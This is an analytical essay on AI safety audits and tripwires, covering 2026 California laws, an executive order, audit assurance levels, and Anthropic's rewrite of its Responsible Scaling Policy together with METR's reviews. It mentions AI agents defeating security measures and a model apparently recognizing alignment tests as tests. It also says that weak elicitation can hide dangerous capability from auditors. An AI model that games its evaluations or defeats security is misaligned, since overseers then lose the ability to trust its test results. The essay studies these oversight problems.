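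On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. SB 813 provides for the state to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise. The text of the act, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves the criteria to a state agency. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the register must exist by 1 January 2029, and from that date only auditors on it may carry out the audits that the law covers.

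Both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, also included assessments of a model against an "advanced safety standard". The difference matters for tripwires because an auditor who checks compliance with SB 53 can find that a company followed its framework even if the framework is too weak to catch a dangerous model.

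Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom went further with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites recent cases of AI agents defeating security measures and hacking other companies. The order sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verification organizations must meet. It also asks for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether the state could make verification compulsory. One proposal would place verifiers inside developers' offices to carry out regular audits. Another would require independent verification of companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, under standards that a verification organization considers adequate. This second proposal would give private verifiers a say in which standards are adequate, a power that Karnofsky's papers never assigned to anyone.

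The industry is divided over the California laws. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would add separate state rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and called on Congress to adopt national "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, which sound much like legally binding tripwires.

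The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of risk than the American state laws. In a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, the code fully includes both deliberate misuse and unintended behavior by AI systems, while California's SB 53 and New York's law include them only in part. The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

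Karnofsky was closer on the timing of regulation than on the order of the steps. Illinois required audits 22 months after his paper, within the period he suggested, and SB 53 arrived in half the time he had imagined for regulation. But he expected companies to experiment first, standards bodies to write down what worked, and legislators to build on those standards. Legislators have instead required disclosure and audits before the standards exist. In October 2026, the Transparency Coalition could name only one generally recognized framework for managing AI risk, a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023.

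### How far today's assessments fall short of audits

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and measures its practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. They concluded that such auditing did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any paying customer. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when the evaluators did the work, what they examined and what they published.

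The assessments were also narrow. Evaluators mostly tested the models themselves and seldom looked at a company's safeguards or how its managers make safety decisions. They typically examined a system once, although companies keep changing their systems after release. Because participation was voluntary, the evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

The proposal describes four levels of assurance for audits. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the earliest examples. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to the second level, where auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.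 Neither of the top two levels is technically or organizationally feasible yet.

An auditor at the first level can therefore give only limited reassurance about a tripwire. If a company has not tried hard enough to bring out a model's best performance, the model will look safe in its tests, and an auditor who works mainly from the company's results may not find out. The auditor would need far more access to rule out deliberate concealment.

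Brundage and colleagues also draw warnings from other industries. They blame excessive self-certification for letting commercial pressure override safety concerns about the Boeing 737 MAX. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors will probably depend on a few clients too, because so few companies build the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues would leave the audits to private organizations, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, but would put a government-backed "auditor of auditors" above them. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Several of them work for groups that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit if audits became routine, though their criticism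 of existing assessments also applies to their own employers.

Passing an audit could also help a company considerably in court. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that third-party verification might reduce developers' exposure to lawsuits, and present this as a reason for companies to welcome it. That is reasonable if the audit is thorough, but a shallow one would give the company the legal benefit while adding little to public safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The Center's overview of American proposals, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it remains notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

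## What became of the idea after Karnofsky joined Anthropic?

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy about a year after the company adopted it, around the time his first Carnegie paper came out. He joined full-time in January 2025, with the policy as his main job, and began pressing for a rewrite the next month. Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and Karnofsky, who had led the rewrite, wrote a long defense of it the same day. He said the views in the defense were his own, not the company's.

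### From required protections to public goals

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* obliged the company to have the protections for each threshold ready in time. In the 2026 policy, now at version 3.4, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit on its own to the industry-wide measures.

At the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic promises much less than it recommends. It recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its models won't help anyone cause a catastrophe, including attackers backed by a leading state and the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic promises to research much stronger security, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble, test its models' alignment regularly, and report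 the results. It could do all of this without meeting its own recommendation. For basic weapons advice, the company still promises to keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless. In April 2026 Anthropic added a reminder that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

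Anthropic now publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls nonbinding. One goal from February 2026 was to develop an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic again judged its own work, but it could compare its results with the outsiders'.

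Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a risk report explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. Karnofsky expected these reports to be more honest than the old assessments because they don't have to conclude that the company has met a standard. The August 2026 report gives this view some support. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had overlooked a set of platforms in its February report. It raised its estimate of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged that it was now more likely to have missed similar problems. A company that had to conclude it met a standard might not have volunteered this, although Anthropic's original estimate had stood for months by then.

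### The pressure to find that a model is safe

Karnofsky begins his case for the rewrite with what the old policy did well. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic's researchers prioritized classifiers, separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Many teams with other work to do had to help keep the classifiers running, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have managed this without a public goal that everyone knew its leaders supported. But he was unsure whether this particular goal deserved so much effort.

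Karnofsky thought the effect on security was mixed. Anthropic hired more security staff and limited how fast data could leave its systems, but he worried that the focus on model weights had drawn attention away from ordinary security. Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed it required protection against theft by sophisticated colleagues with authorized access to the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available.

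In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed the standard to exclude such insiders. It explained that the weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to allow this. That may well be right, but a company that writes its own standard can also narrow it just when it has to meet it.

The next thresholds were much harder to prepare for. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be similar. In its official explanation of the rewrite, Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that security against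 the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have done the company extreme damage, and Karnofsky saw little benefit to the public. He described "enormous" pressure to declare that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the protections were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure himself.

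Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about his case for looser rules. His description of the pressure is more credible, because it reflects badly on the company's earlier assessments. It also shows a weakness in any if-then commitment that a company judges for itself, because the more demanding the "then" is, the more the company loses by admitting that the "if" has been met. When test results are unclear, as they were for weapons advice and AI research, this incentive can influence the decision even if everyone acts in good faith.

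A company can relieve the pressure by making the consequences milder or by letting someone else decide. In version 3, Anthropic mostly chose milder consequences.

### Why not pause and raise the alarm?

Some people thought that a company in this position should accept the consequences, stop, and tell the world why. Karnofsky replied that the company would probably be in a "grey zone", unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high. He and others had imagined a single line that a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough to persuade governments to act. Anthropic entered the grey zone on weapons advice in 2025 and stayed there. It says laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

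Karnofsky expected that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would look deluded, and that its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argued that a company that looks likely to win the race is more persuasive when it asks everyone to slow down. He objected to promising a unilateral pause in advance, because so much would depend on the politics and the evidence at the time, but he did not rule out ever pausing unilaterally.

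The argument is stronger on the evidence than on the politics. One critic replied that Anthropic helps create the political climate it treats as a fixed constraint. The critic wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. And if good evidence always arrives a model generation late, the company will already have built the next model by the time it has that evidence.

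Much of the disagreement comes from different views of how hard the problem is. Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", because he thinks modest improvements lower the odds of disaster. Someone who thinks only drastic measures would help will care much less whether the goals are achievable. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He credits the company with taking stands that required sacrifice and with a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture. He thinks its approach can succeed if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone otherwise.

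### Who reviews the risk reports?

Version 3 requires Anthropic to obtain a full external review only when a risk report covers a model that has already crossed the automated AI research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. He thought it should do so next time at the latest.

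In a full review, the outsiders receive a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, but they can't block a release. The chief executive makes the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that competitors create anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve.

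Karnofsky gave several reasons for making review compulsory so late. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and speak about it with great authority. If the reviewer were unreasonable, Anthropic would have little recourse, because it can't argue in public about private details. Almost nobody had experience with such reviews. He hoped that a distant deadline would push Anthropic to practice and would show potential reviewers that there would be demand for their work. He conceded that the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower, and that it was set where it was partly for lack of time.

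He also thought it would be hard to find reviewers who were independent enough. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company. He thought government agencies were unlikely to want to comment publicly on individual companies. The policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. It also warns against teams that depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

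METR, which had helped Karnofsky develop these policies in 2023, carried out the early reviews. The pilot, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR considered this review much closer to the scrutiny it wanted, but said that its practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

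The later reviews show what an outsider can add. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, but the survey had too few participants, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results.

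METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in March about Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but suspected that the model sometimes recognized Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, which would make the results less reliable. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In both cases, its reassurance came partly from events after the release, which a reviewer who has to decide beforehand whether a release is safe can't use as evidence.

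The terms of these reviews have also varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. METR had far more access for its November assessment of AI research, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

Anthropic reduced the number of employees entitled to read the fully unredacted report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it. Since July, the company has had to share it with at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

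### Did the original idea promise a pause?

Many critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another critic said people had made career decisions because of the policy.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause alone. But he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, and he said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal.

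His 2024 Carnegie paper partly supports each side. Its definition of an if-then commitment includes "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", with no exception for competition. But later in the paper, Karnofsky returned to the danger that careless companies would overtake careful ones. He suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, letting a company stop keeping them if a rival that had made none was close to building more capable models. The exception was therefore in his proposal from the start, but it was optional. He also consistently presented regulation as the goal.

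The paper referred readers to METR's 2023 version of the clause, which was much stricter. A developer could continue only if it believed the risks from other companies' progress were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer then had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

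Anthropic rewrote its policy without making any such declaration. Karnofsky thought that invoking the clause in the grey zone would alarm nobody and teach other companies that they could drop their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. Version 3 keeps some of METR's conditions but drops the requirement that Anthropic stop unless it can justify an exception. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because of its competitors, it must publish how it compares with them and what it did to encourage regulation.

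Anthropic's earlier language is harder to reconcile with Karnofsky's reading. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, the company called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, likewise says that the company had originally committed to pause if its protections were not ready.

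Karnofsky points out that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers had no similar ones. The sentence that introduces the 2025 version contains no such exception. Karnofsky's own position has changed less than his critics suggest, and Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent in their conversations. But Anthropic had made a firmer promise than the one Karnofsky described, and people had reason to believe it.

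### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold. On 9 November 2026, it had judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told prospective investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling in the pace of progress whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

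Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold had been a close call for months. In August, Anthropic publicly reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the same report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

This fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid once admitting it has reached a threshold no longer forces it to stop. Another explanation is that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and companies can face legal trouble for misleading investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

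It is unclear whether the announcement makes external review mandatory. The requirement applies when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its decision on models it has not built yet. The next report is due by February 2027. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

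In February, Karnofsky had written that he didn't believe a policy like this one would make any leading AI company slow down significantly by itself. The six-week delay doesn't clearly prove him wrong. Amodei presented it as a first voluntary step toward legislation he was proposing, smaller-scale research continued, and Karnofsky thought the old policy could require a far longer pause, potentially lasting years. Still, Anthropic delayed a major training run without waiting for its competitors, and no law required it to.

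Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He asked lawmakers to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. He also wants the government to be able to block risky training, and he wants limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI.

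Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators before he proposed making them compulsory. This follows the route to regulation that Karnofsky now thinks is most promising, where companies adopt a practice and lawmakers then require it. A government power to block training would go further than version 3, under which Anthropic's own leaders decide whether to proceed.
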